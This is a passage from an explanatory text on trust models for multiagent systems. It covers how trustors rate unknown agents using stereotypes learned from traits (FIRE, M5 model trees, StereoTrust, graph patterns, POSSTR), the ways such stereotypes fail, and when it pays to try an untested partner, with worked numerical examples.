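CARP can work without identifying which claims are true, but it requires an estimate of how often satisfied buyers complain by mistake. Yang and colleagues suggest estimating this from the sellers with the fewest complaints, which works if nearly honest sellers are the largest group. The complaints must also come from real buyers, because a rival that posts enough false ones could push an honest seller above the 7.5 percent limit. Yang and colleagues leave collusion among sellers to future work. The rule can act only after complaints arrive, so it does not protect the first buyers of a dishonest newcomer.

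## Judging strangers by their resemblance to known agents

A newcomer's first customers have no complaints, reports or references to go on. But they can usually see some of its traits, such as who owns it, where it runs or which certificates it holds, and an established trustor remembers how other agents with the same traits behaved. A stereotype is a rule that links traits to an expected level of trustworthiness. Stereotypes let a trustor give different strangers different starting scores instead of giving everyone 0.5.

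### Defaults written by hand

Early trust models left it to an agent's owner to write the rules for judging strangers by their resemblance to known agents. One of these models, Regret, gives an agent a default reputation based on its role, called system reputation. Huynh and colleagues object that this default is useful only if somebody supplies knowledge about the particular market. They acknowledge that the role-based rules in their own model, FIRE, have the same requirement.

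A FIRE rule has five parts: the trustor's role, the trustee's role, the aspect of the service it concerns, the strength of the owner's belief in the rule (from 0 to 1), and the expected performance (from −1 to +1). One example is

(buyer, seller, quality, 0.3, −0.2)

This rule leads a buyer to expect slightly lower quality than the seller agreed to deliver, but the owner believes it only weakly. A second rule, with a strength of 0.8, sets the expected performance of government sellers at 0, meaning that they deliver what they agreed. When a buyer meets a government seller, both rules apply, and FIRE averages them by strength:

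(0.3 × −0.2 + 0.8 × 0) / (0.3 + 0.8) = −0.05

Handwritten rules work in a new society, before any agent has experience to learn from. They can also include facts that an agent might never discover by trading. Under another of FIRE's rules, for example, an agent expects complete honesty from a team-mate with the same owner. But the rules are only as good as the owner's knowledge. A bad experience with one seller lowers that seller's trust value but doesn't change the rule applied to the next seller.

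### Swift trust in temporary teams

Christopher Burnett, Timothy Norman and Katia Sycara proposed in *Bootstrapping Trust Evaluations through Stereotypes* (2010) that agents should learn such rules from their own experience. They drew on research into human teams formed for a single job. In 1996 the organisational researchers Debra Meyerson, Karl Weick and Roderick Kramer used the idea of "swift trust" to explain how film crews and cockpit crews can work together immediately, although their members may never have met. Members apply expectations from earlier teams to the roles people fill in the new one. A director who has worked with many competent sound engineers will rely on a new one from the first morning, and will reconsider if the recordings are bad.

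Agents in short-lived groups are in a similar position. A record of one agent is of little use after that agent leaves, but a stereotype drawn from many records still applies to the members of the next group.

The comparison with people is imperfect. A sound engineer has usually been trained and selected for the job, so the role itself is evidence of competence. A software agent's traits may have no such history, so the trustor has to find out which traits, if any, are associated with good behaviour.

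### Learning a tree of traits

In the 2010 model, each trustor stores its opinions of the trustees it has dealt with and the traits it can see in each of them. After every L new experiences, it learns its stereotypes again:

1. It converts its opinion of each known trustee into a score between 0 and 1.
2. It lists each trustee's traits next to that score.
3. It runs M5, a learning algorithm that Ross Quinlan published in 1992, on the list. The result is a model tree, a series of questions about traits that leads to a predicted score.
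4. When it meets a stranger, it follows the questions through the tree and uses the predicted score as the stranger's base rate.

Suppose a trustor knows eight providers, which differ in whether they hold a security certificate and whether they run in Europe. Their scores are as follows:

| | Certificate | No certificate |
|---|---|---|
| In Europe | 0.85, 0.75 | 0.45, 0.30 |
| Elsewhere | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.35, 0.30 |

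M5 first divides the providers by whichever trait most reduces the spread of their scores. The standard deviation of all eight scores is 0.23. Dividing them by region leaves an average standard deviation of 0.23 within the two halves, so region does not help. Dividing them by certificate reduces it to 0.05. M5 therefore divides them by certificate first, and predicts 0.8 for a stranger with a certificate and 0.35 for a stranger without one.

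With more providers, the tree could include more questions along each branch. For instance, region might matter only among providers without a certificate. M5 can also place a small linear formula at the end of a branch instead of a single average, which distinguishes a model tree from simpler decision trees. It then removes questions that add too little to the accuracy of the predictions.

### How the stereotype gives way to evidence

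The prediction enters subjective logic as the base rate, which has the weight of two imaginary outcomes. Suppose the stranger with the certificate is in fact a poor provider that succeeds in only a quarter of its dealings. The table shows how its score changes, and what the score would be with no stereotype or with the unfavourable one:

| Trustor's own record | Base rate 0.8 | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.35 |
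|---|---|---|---|
| No dealings | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 1 good, 3 bad | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 10 good, 30 bad | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The favourable stereotype still adds 0.10 to the provider's score after four dealings, but less than 0.02 after forty. It does not reduce the trustor's uncertainty, which remains at 1 until the first dealing. A trustor that looks at the whole opinion can therefore tell that the 0.80 comes from other agents' behaviour, not the stranger's own.

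A predicted base rate can help a stranger get a first job when it would otherwise be shut out. An incumbent with six good and four bad outcomes scores 0.583 from a base rate of 0.5. The stranger with the certificate scores higher, so it gets a trial. A stranger without the certificate is worse off than before because it now starts at 0.35.

Because the stereotype has a fixed weight of two outcomes, the trustor's own record already counts for twice as much after four dealings. This limits the harm from a misleading stereotype, though an accurate one should count for more. In the example, all four providers with certificates scored between 0.75 and 0.85. If the trustor fully relied on that consistency, it would give the stereotype the weight of about a hundred outcomes and attribute three failures in four dealings to bad luck.

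### Borrowing other agents' stereotypes

A trustor that has just arrived knows no agents from which to learn a tree. It can instead ask established trustors what their trees predict for a given stranger, and combine the answers into a base rate. Burnett, Norman and Sycara call this stereotypical reputation. Each answer counts in proportion to the accuracy of the stereotype behind it. Suppose one witness predicts 0.8 and has a weight of 0.9, while another predicts 0.4 and has a weight of 0.3. The base rate is then

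(0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.70

Unlike ordinary reputation, stereotypical reputation can help when both the trustor and the trustee are new, because it needs only a witness who has met agents like the trustee. It cannot help in a new society, where no agents have interacted yet.

The method still relies on what other agents report, and a witness can lie about a stereotype as easily as about a past dealing. However, a later version of the work, *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems* (Burnett, Norman and Sycara, 2013), shows how stereotyping can also help a trustor detect unwanted bias in the opinions it receives about trustees.

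### Results in short-lived groups

The 2010 paper tested the model in a simulation with 20 trustors and 500 trustees over 800 rounds. Each trustee had one of five behaviour profiles, which determined how well it tended to perform. Agents worked in groups that disbanded after five rounds, and trustors relearned their stereotypes after every 100 experiences. A trustor that had one experience per round would therefore have had no stereotypes of its own for the first 100 rounds.

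In one test, trustors could deal only with members of their current group, but they could all get the same reports from everyone. The average result of the trustors that used stereotypes rose above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the others settled near 0.6.

In another test, half of the trustees left each round and new ones took their place. Trustors with stereotypes still averaged about 0.8, against about 0.5 for those without. The average trustee stayed for two rounds. If each trustor dealt once a round, it would deal with each trustee an average of 0.08 times, so records of individuals were almost useless. But the profiles did not change, so stereotypes learned from earlier trustees still fitted the new ones.

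The two kinds of trustor did equally well when the trustees had only meaningless traits. This is reassuring, because a learning algorithm can find accidental patterns in a few examples and make bad choices based on them. The simulation is weaker evidence about the size of the benefit in a real market, because its designers decided which traits went with which profile and so built in a strong link between traits and behaviour. The tests show that the trees can discover such a link when it exists, but real agents may not have one.

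### Groups instead of trees

A year before the 2010 model, *Stereotrust* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2009) presented a simpler method that sorts agents into groups. A longer account, *Trust beyond reputation* (Liu, Datta and Rzadca, 2011), traces part of the idea to economists' work on firms. A customer can treat a company's reputation as the sum of its employees' reputations, and use it as a first estimate of an employee they have never met.

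Each trustor defines its own groups, and an agent can belong to several. To find traits worth using, the trustor labels the agents it knows as honest or dishonest and measures how mixed the labels are. If h is the share of honest agents, the measure is

entropy = −h × log₂(h) − (1 − h) × log₂(1 − h)

Entropy is 1 for an even mixture and 0 if all the agents have the same label. The information gain of a trait is how much entropy falls, on average, when the trustor divides the agents by that trait. If the trustor counts the four highest-scoring of the eight providers above as honest, the certificate has a gain of 1, the maximum, and region has a gain of 0. The trustor keeps the traits with the highest gains.

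To judge a stranger, the trustor takes every group to which the stranger certainly belongs, adds up its own good and bad dealings with the members, and calculates a beta score for the group. It then averages the group scores, weighted by its number of dealings with each group. Suppose a reader wants to judge a reviewer who writes about both audio equipment and computer games. The reader has found 18 of 20 reviews by audio enthusiasts useful, and 4 of 10 by game enthusiasts. The groups score 19/22 = 0.864 and 5/12 = 0.417, and the reviewer scores

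(20/30) × 0.864 + (10/30) × 0.417 = 0.71

These weights reflect how often the judging agent has dealt with each group, not how well group membership predicts behavior. A large group of very different agents can therefore outweigh a small group of very similar ones, though choosing traits by information gain should remove the worst cases.

Liu and colleagues consider explicit groups easier for a person to understand than M5's trees. But an average of groups cannot represent the effect of a trait that matters only in combination with another, unless the trustor creates a group for that combination.

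Such stereotypes seem most reliable when there is a clear reason for the link. Liu and colleagues give the example of a network whose users back up files on one another's computers. A computer in Tokyo may learn that its time online overlaps more with computers in Hong Kong and Beijing than with computers in London and New York. It can then choose a new partner in Hong Kong without any record of that computer's past behavior.

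### A test on real ratings

Liu and colleagues also tested StereoTrust on data from Epinions, a website where people reviewed products and rated the usefulness of each other's reviews. The data covered 5,215 users, 224,500 reviews and about five million ratings. Each rating of another user's review was a dealing, and it counted as good if the rating was "Very Helpful" or "Most Helpful". The groups were product categories, and users belonged to each category in which they had written or rated a review. For 20 trustors and 150 reviewers, the researchers compared the predicted trust with the average rating the reviewer's work had received.

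StereoTrust was also tested in an extended version, d-StereoTrust, which divides each group into members that have mostly served the trustor well and members that have mostly served it badly. The trustor then asks other agents how often the stranger has satisfied them. Suppose the good members have satisfied the trustor 90 percent of the time, the bad members 20 percent, and the stranger has satisfied others 70 percent of the time. The stranger's rate differs from the good members' by 0.2 and from the bad members' by 0.5. The trustor weights the two subgroups in inverse proportion to these distances, so the good members get a weight of 0.71 and the bad members 0.29.

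Because over 91 percent of the ratings on Epinions were good, Liu and colleagues also simulated a more hostile site, where 40 percent of the 200 agents were dishonest. Honest and dishonest agents there mostly wrote in different categories. The table shows the average error of each method's predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Needs reports about the stranger? | Error on Epinions | Error on the hostile site |
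|---|---|---|---|
| StereoTrust | No | 0.101 | 0.179 |
| d-StereoTrust | Yes | 0.051 | 0.101 |
| Good and bad halves without groups | Yes | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Average of reports from trusted group members | Yes | 0.129 | above 0.101 (no exact figure published) |
| Average of reports from any agent | Yes | not tested | 0.154 |
| EigenTrust | Yes | not tested | 0.126 |

On Epinions, StereoTrust had a smaller error than an average of reports about the reviewer, although it used no information about how the reviewer's own work had been received. Liu and colleagues still describe the fit as poor. Most trustors had seen few bad reviews, so they formed hardly any negative stereotypes and overrated the weaker reviewers. When nearly everyone is good, a trustor that gave every stranger the same high score might have done about as well, but the comparison did not include one. It therefore does not show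 how much of the accuracy came from the stereotypes.

The reviewers in this test were strangers to the trustors but not newcomers to the site. To get a reliable average for comparison, the researchers left out reviews with fewer than 50 ratings, and a new reviewer's work would seldom have had that many. The much better results of d-StereoTrust are even less relevant to newcomers, because without reports from others the method is the same as plain StereoTrust.

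On the hostile site, plain StereoTrust had an average error of 0.131 for honest agents and 0.259 for dishonest ones, and misjudging dishonest agents would do a trustor the most harm. The trustor in each run was a single honest agent. Honest agents mostly rated reviews in the categories they shared with other honest agents, so they probably had less experience with dishonest ones.

Borrowing stereotypes helped with this problem, but Liu and colleagues criticise the 2010 model for not specifying how a trustor should choose the agents it borrows from. In their scheme, each trustor keeps a list of stereotype providers, starting with agents it already knows or, if it knows none, with random ones. It scores each provider by the share of its predictions that come true, using the beta formula, and asks the highest scorers. A provider should share a stereotype only after enough dealings with the group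 to be confident of it. By a standard statistical bound, it takes 185 dealings to know a group's success rate to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence.

Ten trustors, each with fewer than five dealings, tried this scheme on the hostile site. Their average error was 0.124, compared with 0.143 when they borrowed from random agents. Experienced trustors that used only their own stereotypes had a higher error of 0.179. The improvement came almost entirely from dishonest strangers, for whom the error fell from 0.259 to 0.121. The experienced trustors' results varied widely between runs, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, the comparison suggests that even an established trustor may gain from other agents' stereotypes, particularly about kinds of agents it has rarely met.

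### Patterns in a web of facts

Owner, role and region are simple traits, which an agent either has or lacks. In a follow-up paper summarised by Liu and colleagues, Burnett, Norman and Sycara list other possible sources, including an agent's social relations and the number of times it has done a task, but they did not test them in an application. STAGE, the 2016 method of Şensoy and colleagues, can use social relations by looking for patterns in a graph of everything the trustor knows about an agent.

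Şensoy, Yilmaz and Norman, in *Discovering Frequent Patterns to Bootstrap Trust*, had set out the approach in 2013 with the example of dishonest sellers who change their profiles whenever their reputation falls. Each new profile has a different name, email address and website, so a trustor that compares these details directly finds nothing in common. But the sellers may always use free hosting services, and a trustor could learn to be wary of that habit. Finding it takes several steps:

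1. The trustor describes each known agent as a graph, in which arrows link the agent to facts about it, such as its location, email address and website.
2. A reasoning program adds facts that follow from general knowledge. If a seller's website is on Blogspot, for example, the program adds that Blogspot is a free web host.
3. The trustor replaces the label of each individual item, such as a particular website, with a question mark and keeps its name as a separate property. Two sellers with different free websites now share a pattern.
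4. It labels agents with scores of at least 0.75 as trustworthy and those with scores of 0.4 or less as untrustworthy, and searches for patterns that are common in one class and rare in the other.
5. It gives every known agent a list of ones and zeros that records which patterns the agent's graph contains, and runs M5 on these lists. As in the 2010 model, the prediction becomes the stranger's base rate.

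In the 2013 simulation, a pattern qualified if it appeared in at least 10 percent of one class and in fewer than 5 percent of the other. The rule keeps the search manageable but can discard useful patterns. A pattern found in 90 percent of untrustworthy agents and 6 percent of trustworthy ones would fail the test, even though it would be strong evidence that a stranger is untrustworthy.

The simulation had 20 trustors and 100 trustees, with five equally common behaviour profiles. In each of 500 rounds, every trustor saw ten random trustees and chose the one with the highest score, using its own record and honest reports from ten other trustors. The best profile almost always succeeded and the worst almost never did. By the averages and spreads that the researchers set, a trustor choosing at random would have succeeded about 47 percent of the time. Şensoy and colleagues compared the beta reputation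 system, the 2010 stereotype model and their own method under three conditions:

| What predicted behaviour | Beta reputation system | 2010 stereotypes | Graph patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fell as turnover rose | Fell as turnover rose | Fell as turnover rose |
| Simple traits | Fell as turnover rose | Stayed high | Stayed high |
| Patterns | Fell as turnover rose | Fell as turnover rose | Stayed high |

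All three methods found the best trustees when there was no turnover and nothing predicted trustees' behaviour, because trustors had time to build up records of individuals. Stereotypes made a difference only when trustees left before trustors could build up these records.

The patterns in the third condition were deliberately hard to find. Some consisted of two kinds of facts that had to occur together, and others involved a fact three links away from the agent. The 2010 model uses only an agent's immediate traits, so it could not learn these patterns. The researchers had built the patterns into the profiles, as in the 2010 simulation. The good result for simple traits confirms the earlier one, but not independently, because Norman worked on both models. The 2016 article by Şensoy and colleagues reports similar results for patterns in agents' social networks. The graph method did clearly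 better than well-known trust models when such patterns predicted behaviour, and at least as well when they did not.

The extra power requires the trustor to have a detailed description of each agent and a shared vocabulary for writing it, whereas the 2010 model can work with only a short list of traits.

Graph patterns also help against whitewashing. The 2013 simulation imitated whitewashing by replacing every trustee that left with a new one of the same profile. Trustors that could not identify a returning cheat still recognised its type and gave it a low base rate from the start. This works as long as the cheat keeps the habits that trustors have learned to associate with cheating.

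## When visible traits mislead

A stereotype gives a stranger a useful starting score only if the trustor can see traits that correlate with behaviour, and the correlation lasts long enough to learn and use. Agents that borrow stereotypes from one another must also mean the same thing by the same description. Finally, the traits of good agents must be hard to fake, because a cheat that discovers which habits give it away can drop them and copy those traits instead.

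### Weak links between traits and behaviour

Burnett, Norman and Sycara weakened the link between traits and behaviour in one of their 2010 tests. Each trustee had the traits of its own behaviour profile with a probability of 0.8 and other traits with a probability of 0.2. Stereotypes then gave only a small gain, which vanished as both probabilities approached 0.5.

Suppose there are five equally common profiles, and a trait appears in 80 percent of agents with one profile and 20 percent of agents with each of the others. Seeing the trait raises the probability of the first profile from 20 percent to 0.8/(0.8 + 4 × 0.2), or 50 percent, so a trustor that assumes that profile whenever it sees the trait is wrong half the time. If the trait appears in half the agents of every profile, seeing it leaves the probability at 20 percent.

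When visible traits don't predict quality, how much a trustor loses by using them depends on whether it lets the stereotype override its own records. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Stereotypes*, Sreenivas and Cohen simulated ten buyers and 250 sellers over 500 rounds. In each round, a buyer saw 25 random sellers and picked one. Every seller had eight visible traits and a fixed quality between 0 and 1. Four of the traits determined quality in one version of the market, and none did in the other.

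When the traits were informative, a buyer that could see every seller's true quality earned 458 of a possible 500 points. Cautious buyers, which consulted their own records first and used stereotypes only for sellers they did not know, earned 432. When the traits were meaningless, the cautious buyers earned about 12 percent less, while buyers that always used stereotypes earned about half a point per round, no better than choosing at random. The 2010 model resembles the cautious buyers because the trustor's own record gradually outweighs the base rate.

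Sreenivas and Cohen found the same ordering, with the cautious strategy doing best, in ratings from 145 people who had each reviewed more than 500 businesses on Yelp. However, the two traits in this test were a business's average rating and its number of reviews. A newly opened business has neither, so the test supports this way of combining stereotypes with records but not using stereotypes to judge newcomers.

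### Comparing a stranger with oneself

If only a few traits are informative, a trustor needs experience to find out which ones. In 2017, Player and Griffiths proposed a method that lets the trustor start from its own behaviour instead. It draws on evolutionary models in which individuals cooperate with others that carry similar visible marks, called tags.

The trustor keeps a table with an entry for every tag and every degree of difference between its own version of the tag and a stranger's. At first, each entry holds the trustor's own behaviour, so a trustor that performs well 80 percent of the time expects 0.8 from everyone. (If agents in the system favour those similar to themselves, the entries for larger differences start lower.) After each dealing, the trustor moves the relevant entries 30 percent of the way towards its new trust in the partner. If that trust is 0.4, an entry of 0.8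 falls to 0.68. A second table records the average error of each entry, since a tag that keeps giving wrong predictions is probably irrelevant. The stranger's base rate is

sum over all tags of [expected behaviour × (1 − average error)] / number of tags

Suppose a stranger's region predicts 0.8 with an average error of 0.05, and its choice of logo predicts 0.5 with an error of 0.4. The base rate is (0.76 + 0.30)/2 = 0.53. The formula divides by the number of tags, not by the sum of the weights, so an unreliable tag lowers the score instead of dropping out of the average. A weighted average would be 1.06/1.55, or 0.68. An incumbent with six good and four bad outcomes scores 0.583, which falls between the two results, so the choice of formula could decide whether the stranger gets a first job.

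In simulations, tags significantly improved trustors' results early on, before they had enough experience to build a tree. In a simpler version from 2019, Player and Griffiths compare all the visible traits at once. If the stranger is similar enough, the trustor expects it to behave as the trustor does, and otherwise the trustor uses 0.5. In their example, two agents are in a place with a faulty signal, and each can infer from its own difficulties that the other is currently unreliable, without first going through a series of failed dealings.

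Both versions assume that whatever makes two agents look alike also makes them behave alike. They also require the trustor to know how well it performs the kind of work it wants to buy. An agent that only buys may not know this.

### Hidden and misread traits

A trustor may also misread a trait. When Sreenivas and Cohen gave buyers a one in eight chance of misreading each trait, the cautious buyers lost 8 percent of their earnings, and those that relied mainly on stereotypes lost about 20 percent. Four traits were relevant, and a buyer would read all four correctly only 59 percent of the time. The most important trait accounted for more than half of the range of quality, so misreading it could make a poor seller look like a good one.

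Borrowed stereotypes bring a further difficulty. A witness that has never seen the stranger cannot apply its tree unless the trustor describes the stranger's traits, and the two may understand the description differently. Taylor, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping Trust with Partial and Subjective Observability*, give the example of two taxi customers who disagree about what counts as suitable suitcase storage. Their model, POSSTR, learns to translate between agents:

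1. The trustor and the witness compare their descriptions of trustees that both have seen, whether or not they have dealt with them.
2. For each trait that the witness might see, a simple statistical method called naive Bayes learns to predict it from the trustor's description.
3. The trustor describes the stranger, and these predictions together form the description that the witness would probably have given.
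4. The witness's tree turns the translated description into an expected level of trustworthiness.
5. The trustor averages the answers from all witnesses with its own prediction and uses the result as the base rate.

Suppose the trustor says a taxi has suitcase storage if it holds one case, while the witness says so only if it holds four. Both have seen ten taxis that the trustor says have storage, and the witness agrees about two of them. When the trustor's description of a new taxi with storage is translated into the witness's terms, storage will therefore usually be left out, unless another trait, such as being a van, suggests that the witness would include it.

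Taylor and colleagues tested POSSTR in a market of 20 trustors and 100 trustees over 250 rounds. Every agent had a 5 percent chance of being replaced each round. Each trustor chose among ten random trustees with the help of ten random witnesses. When witnesses could always see the trustee, translation made no difference. When they could only recall traits from their own earlier assessments, trustors without translation earned less than those with POSSTR. In the hardest condition, the trustor concealed the trustee's identity, so the witnesses had only a description of the trustee. Trustors without translation then earned much less, but POSSTR's results did not worsen.

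The small market made translation easy to learn. Each trustor saw ten of the 100 trustees per round, so any two trustors had an average of one trustee in common each round. With 10,000 trustees, two trustors would have one in common only about once in a hundred rounds. A newly arrived trustor has no trustees in common with other trustors, so it cannot yet translate their stereotypes, although it needs them most.

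### Witnesses with a prejudice

Even a witness that reads traits correctly may be unfair to a class of agents. Burnett and colleagues showed in a 2013 article that stereotypes can help a trustor detect such unfairness. Player and Griffiths describe two kinds of bias from that work, perceptual bias, in which agents perceive the outcomes of dealings differently, and behavioural bias, in which agents treat some partners differently from others.

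The idea is to look for a pattern in a witness's errors. Suppose a trustor and a witness both know eight sellers, half of which use free web hosting:

| Sellers | Trustor's average score | Witness's average score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free hosting | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Paid hosting | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| All eight | 0.725 | 0.525 | 0.20 |

Across all eight sellers, the witness looks only a little harsh. Dividing the sellers by hosting shows that the whole gap comes from those with free hosting. A trustor can find such divisions with the same kind of tree it uses for ordinary stereotypes, by having the tree predict the gap instead of the trustee's score. It can then correct or ignore the witness's reports about sellers with free hosting and trust its other reports.

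TRAVOS, which checks a witness's past reports against outcomes, could not make this distinction. It groups reports by score, so it would discount all of this witness's low scores, including fair warnings about sellers with paid hosting.

A gap between the witness's scores and the trustor's may mean that the witness is prejudiced, or that sellers with free hosting really have treated the witness badly. The trustor can make the same correction either way, as long as those sellers keep treating it as they have so far. But the method works only if the trustor has dealt with such sellers itself. If it has avoided them too, it has no scores to compare with the witness's and cannot detect a prejudice it shares with the witness.

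### Links that change

Agents' behaviour may change while their traits stay the same. When the connection in one region fails, for example, "located in this region" stops being a good sign. Forgetting old evidence at a single rate does not suit agents that change at different times.

Player and Griffiths (2018), in *Addressing Concept Drift in Reputation Assessment*, instead look for when each group of similar agents changes. At each leaf of the stereotype tree, the trustor keeps a list of its outcomes with agents of that type. After each new outcome, it tries every split of the list into an older and a newer part. If the two parts differ by more than a set margin, it deletes the older part and the matching entries in its history, then rebuilds the tree.

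Suppose one branch covers 60 dealings. Of the first 40, 32 went well, but only 6 of the last 20 did. The success rate over all 60 is 0.63. Dropping the first 40 gives 0.30, which is a much better guide to how these agents behave now. A fixed window of the last 100 outcomes would have kept all 60.

The method's performance dropped less than that of a stereotype tree with such a fixed window. Its advantage was larger when each trustee had a 60 percent chance of leaving per round than when the chance was 10 percent, because trustors depended more on stereotypes when turnover was higher. The method works less well if the tree puts several types of agents on one branch, since a change in one type is then harder to detect.

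### When cheats copy a good trait

In these simulations, the designers assigned traits to agents, so a dishonest agent could not adopt a trait to gain trust. Sreenivas and Cohen state that their sellers do not adapt to the buyers. But in an open market, dishonest agents have reason to copy any trait that earns trust, and the trait stops predicting trustworthiness once they do.

Suppose a market has 100 good providers that succeed 90 percent of the time and 100 cheats that succeed 10 percent of the time. Eighty of the good providers display a certain badge. The table shows what happens as more cheats copy it:

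| Cheats with the badge | Success rate with the badge | Success rate without the badge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.90 |

With 80 copies, the badge carries no information. With 100, it is a bad sign, because the only providers without it are the 20 good ones that never adopted it. A trustor that still relied on its old stereotype would avoid the most reliable providers in the market.

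Re-learning limits the damage, because a trustor that overrates the badge keeps hiring providers that display it, sees more of them fail, and lowers its estimate. But trustors in the 2010 tests re-learned their stereotypes only once every 100 experiences, and until then each new imitator would start at 0.81. One failure reduces an imitator's score to 1.62/3, or 0.54, which is below the incumbent's 0.583, so each imitator can cheat each trustor about once before losing its advantage. Checking for change after every outcome, as Player and Griffiths do, should let trustors correct the stereotype sooner.

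Certification can stop a cheat before it displays a misleading trait. If an issuer has to sign the badge, a cheat can't just display a copy and must satisfy, bribe or deceive the issuer. Whether cheating is still profitable depends on the certificate's price. If a certificate costs 10 units and the cheat gains 1 from each victim, it needs more than ten victims to make a profit, whereas an honest provider can spread the cost over years of work. The protection depends on how good the issuer's checks are, and it disappears if the cheat can use one certificate under many names.

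### Good agents in distrusted classes

An unfavourable stereotype is harder to correct, because a trustor that avoids a class gets no new evidence about it. If a class of providers succeeds 70 percent of the time on average, 9 in 100 trustors that try two of them will see both fail. Each provider then scores 0.33, and a stereotype based on them gives the next member of the class the same base rate. The trustor's incumbent scores higher, at 0.583, so the trustor keeps hiring it and never learns that the class succeeds more often than the incumbent, whose true success rate is 0.6.

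A reliable member of the class cannot easily overcome this judgement. Suppose one member succeeds 90 percent of the time and manages to get a first job. If it succeeds at that job, its score rises only to 1.67/3, or 0.56, which is still below the incumbent's. It needs a second success to overtake the incumbent, whereas a stranger with a base rate of 0.5 needs only one.

Borrowing can then spread the mistake, because a newly arrived trustor that requests a stereotype receives the 0.33 without having met any member of the class. The 2010 model gives more weight to accurate stereotypes, but a witness that avoids the class gets no evidence that its prediction is wrong. Some traits also count against newcomers by definition. If a trustor learns that agents with many completed jobs perform better, it will give a low rank to every agent without completed jobs.

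Player and Griffiths propose Class Imbalance Modification, a check for when a trustor's stereotypes do not apply. The trustor groups its past dealings by its partners' traits. If a stranger's traits are not close to those of any group, the trustor ignores its tree and either compares the stranger with itself or uses 0.5. In their tests, a group needed at least three records, so the two failures in the example would not have counted against the rest of the class.

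Using the check together with the comparison with oneself gave the best average results in a market of 20 trustors and 80 trustees. It also made estimates of the whole population more accurate without forcing anyone to experiment. However, a stranger with a base rate of 0.5 still ranks below an incumbent at 0.583, and can overtake it only by resembling a trustor that itself performs well. Once a trustor has had three bad experiences with a class, the check no longer protects the class's other members.

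Retraining the tree does not help an excluded class either, because it would learn from the same two failures. A certificate can help an individual member if it separates good members from the rest, but the trustor must either trust its issuer or already have experience with agents that hold it.

These studies of agent markets measure the harm mainly by what trustors earn, rather than by what they owe the agents they exclude. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity* uses a theoretical model to study the effect on a whole population, where individuals decide whether to help others based on the recipients' reputations. Judging individuals by their group could produce more or less cooperation than judging them by their own actions, depending on how widely reputations were shared. When individuals could change how much they relied on stereotypes, stereotyping could spread and become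 hard to displace, even when it reduced cooperation and left the population open to invasion by individuals that never help.

A trustor can learn that its judgement of the class is wrong only through new dealings with the class, so it has to try a member now and then despite the low score. In the example, one success by a third provider would raise the known members' average score from 0.33 to 0.44 when the trustor next learned its stereotypes. But the trustor estimates that each such trial's chance of success is 0.25 lower than if it hired the incumbent.

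## Trying an unknown partner and limiting the loss

A trustor may have good reason to hire a stranger once, even if it expects the stranger to do worse than its current partner. References, reports and stereotypes all draw on past dealings with the trustee or with agents like it. New evidence about an individual agent comes only from dealing with it, so some trustor has to be the first to hire it.

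### Estimating trust and deciding to rely

Deciding whether to rely on a trustee is separate from estimating how well it will perform, because the decision also depends on what the trustor could gain or lose. Suppose a stranger's estimated chance of success is 0.5. If the trustor gains 12 units from a success and loses 1 from a failure, hiring the stranger gains it 5.5 units on average. With those payoffs swapped, so that a success gains 1 unit and a failure loses 12, the trustor loses 5.5 units on average.

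Burnett, Norman and Sycara observed in *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2011) that researchers had given much less attention to how agents decide whether to rely on a partner than to how they estimate its trustworthiness. They warned that agents may stop dealing with one another altogether when risks are high and trust is low.

### What a trial is worth

Suppose a trustor knows that its incumbent succeeds at a rate of 0.583. It knows nothing about a stranger, whose success rate could equally be anything between 0 and 1. The trustor considers giving the stranger one job:

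- The trial has an expected cost of 0.583 − 0.5 = 0.083 successes.
- Half the time the stranger succeeds. Its estimate rises to 0.667, so the trustor switches to it and expects to gain 0.083 in every later round.
- Half the time the stranger fails. Its estimate falls to 0.333, and the trustor goes back to the incumbent with no further loss.

The average gain is therefore 0.042 per later round, and the trial pays only if more than two rounds follow. (If the trustor is also ready to drop the stranger after a later failure, exactly two rounds are just enough.)

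This is why agents in short-lived groups explore too little. In a group that lasts five rounds, a trial produces a net gain if it starts in the first two rounds, breaks even in the third and produces a net loss after that. Turnover has the same effect. If the stranger has a fixed chance of leaving after each round, a trial is worthwhile only if that chance is below one third. Each trustor's decision is sensible, but the group breaks up before its members learn much about one another.

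A stranger from a distrusted class needs a much more patient trustor. With a base rate of 0.33, the stranger has to succeed twice to overtake the incumbent, so the trustor must be willing to give it a second job if the first goes well. Both jobs go well only 19 percent of the time, and the plan has an expected loss of 0.26 successes. The trustor would need about 17 further rounds to make up that loss.

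Teacy, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2008) turned this reasoning into a general rule in *Sequential Decision Making with Untrustworthy Service Providers*. The trustor adds the expected value of perfect information to each option's expected result. This value is the average gain from learning the option's true quality before choosing. In the example, learning the stranger's true rate would help only if it were above 0.583. The chance of that is 0.417, and the average margin would be 0.208, so the information is worth 0.087. The stranger's total is then 0.587, just above the incumbent's 0.583, so the trustor tries the stranger. After one failure, the stranger's total falls to 0.357. When calculated one round ahead like this, the rule doesn't account for how many rounds remain, so it would recommend the trial even in the last round, when the information is useless.

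Teacy and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated market from an international competition, where agents value paintings and can buy opinions from one another. Only 5 of the 40 agents that served only as sources of opinions were very accurate, so an agent had to explore to find them. An agent using the rule earned over 1.6 times as much as any finalist from the previous two competitions. An agent with the same model of its competitors, but without the bonus for information, finished tenth of eleven. In a test where very accurate sources were as common as middling ones, the agent using the rule did about as well as the previous champion.

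### Rules for how often to explore

Simpler rules fix how often a trustor tries strangers without calculating what it might learn. In FIRE's simulations, a consumer chose between the rated provider with the highest trust value and a random provider it could not rate. Huynh and colleagues used Boltzmann exploration, which makes the choice by chance but favours the option with the higher expected return:

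probability of a trial = e^(S/T) / (e^(S/T) + e^(B/T))

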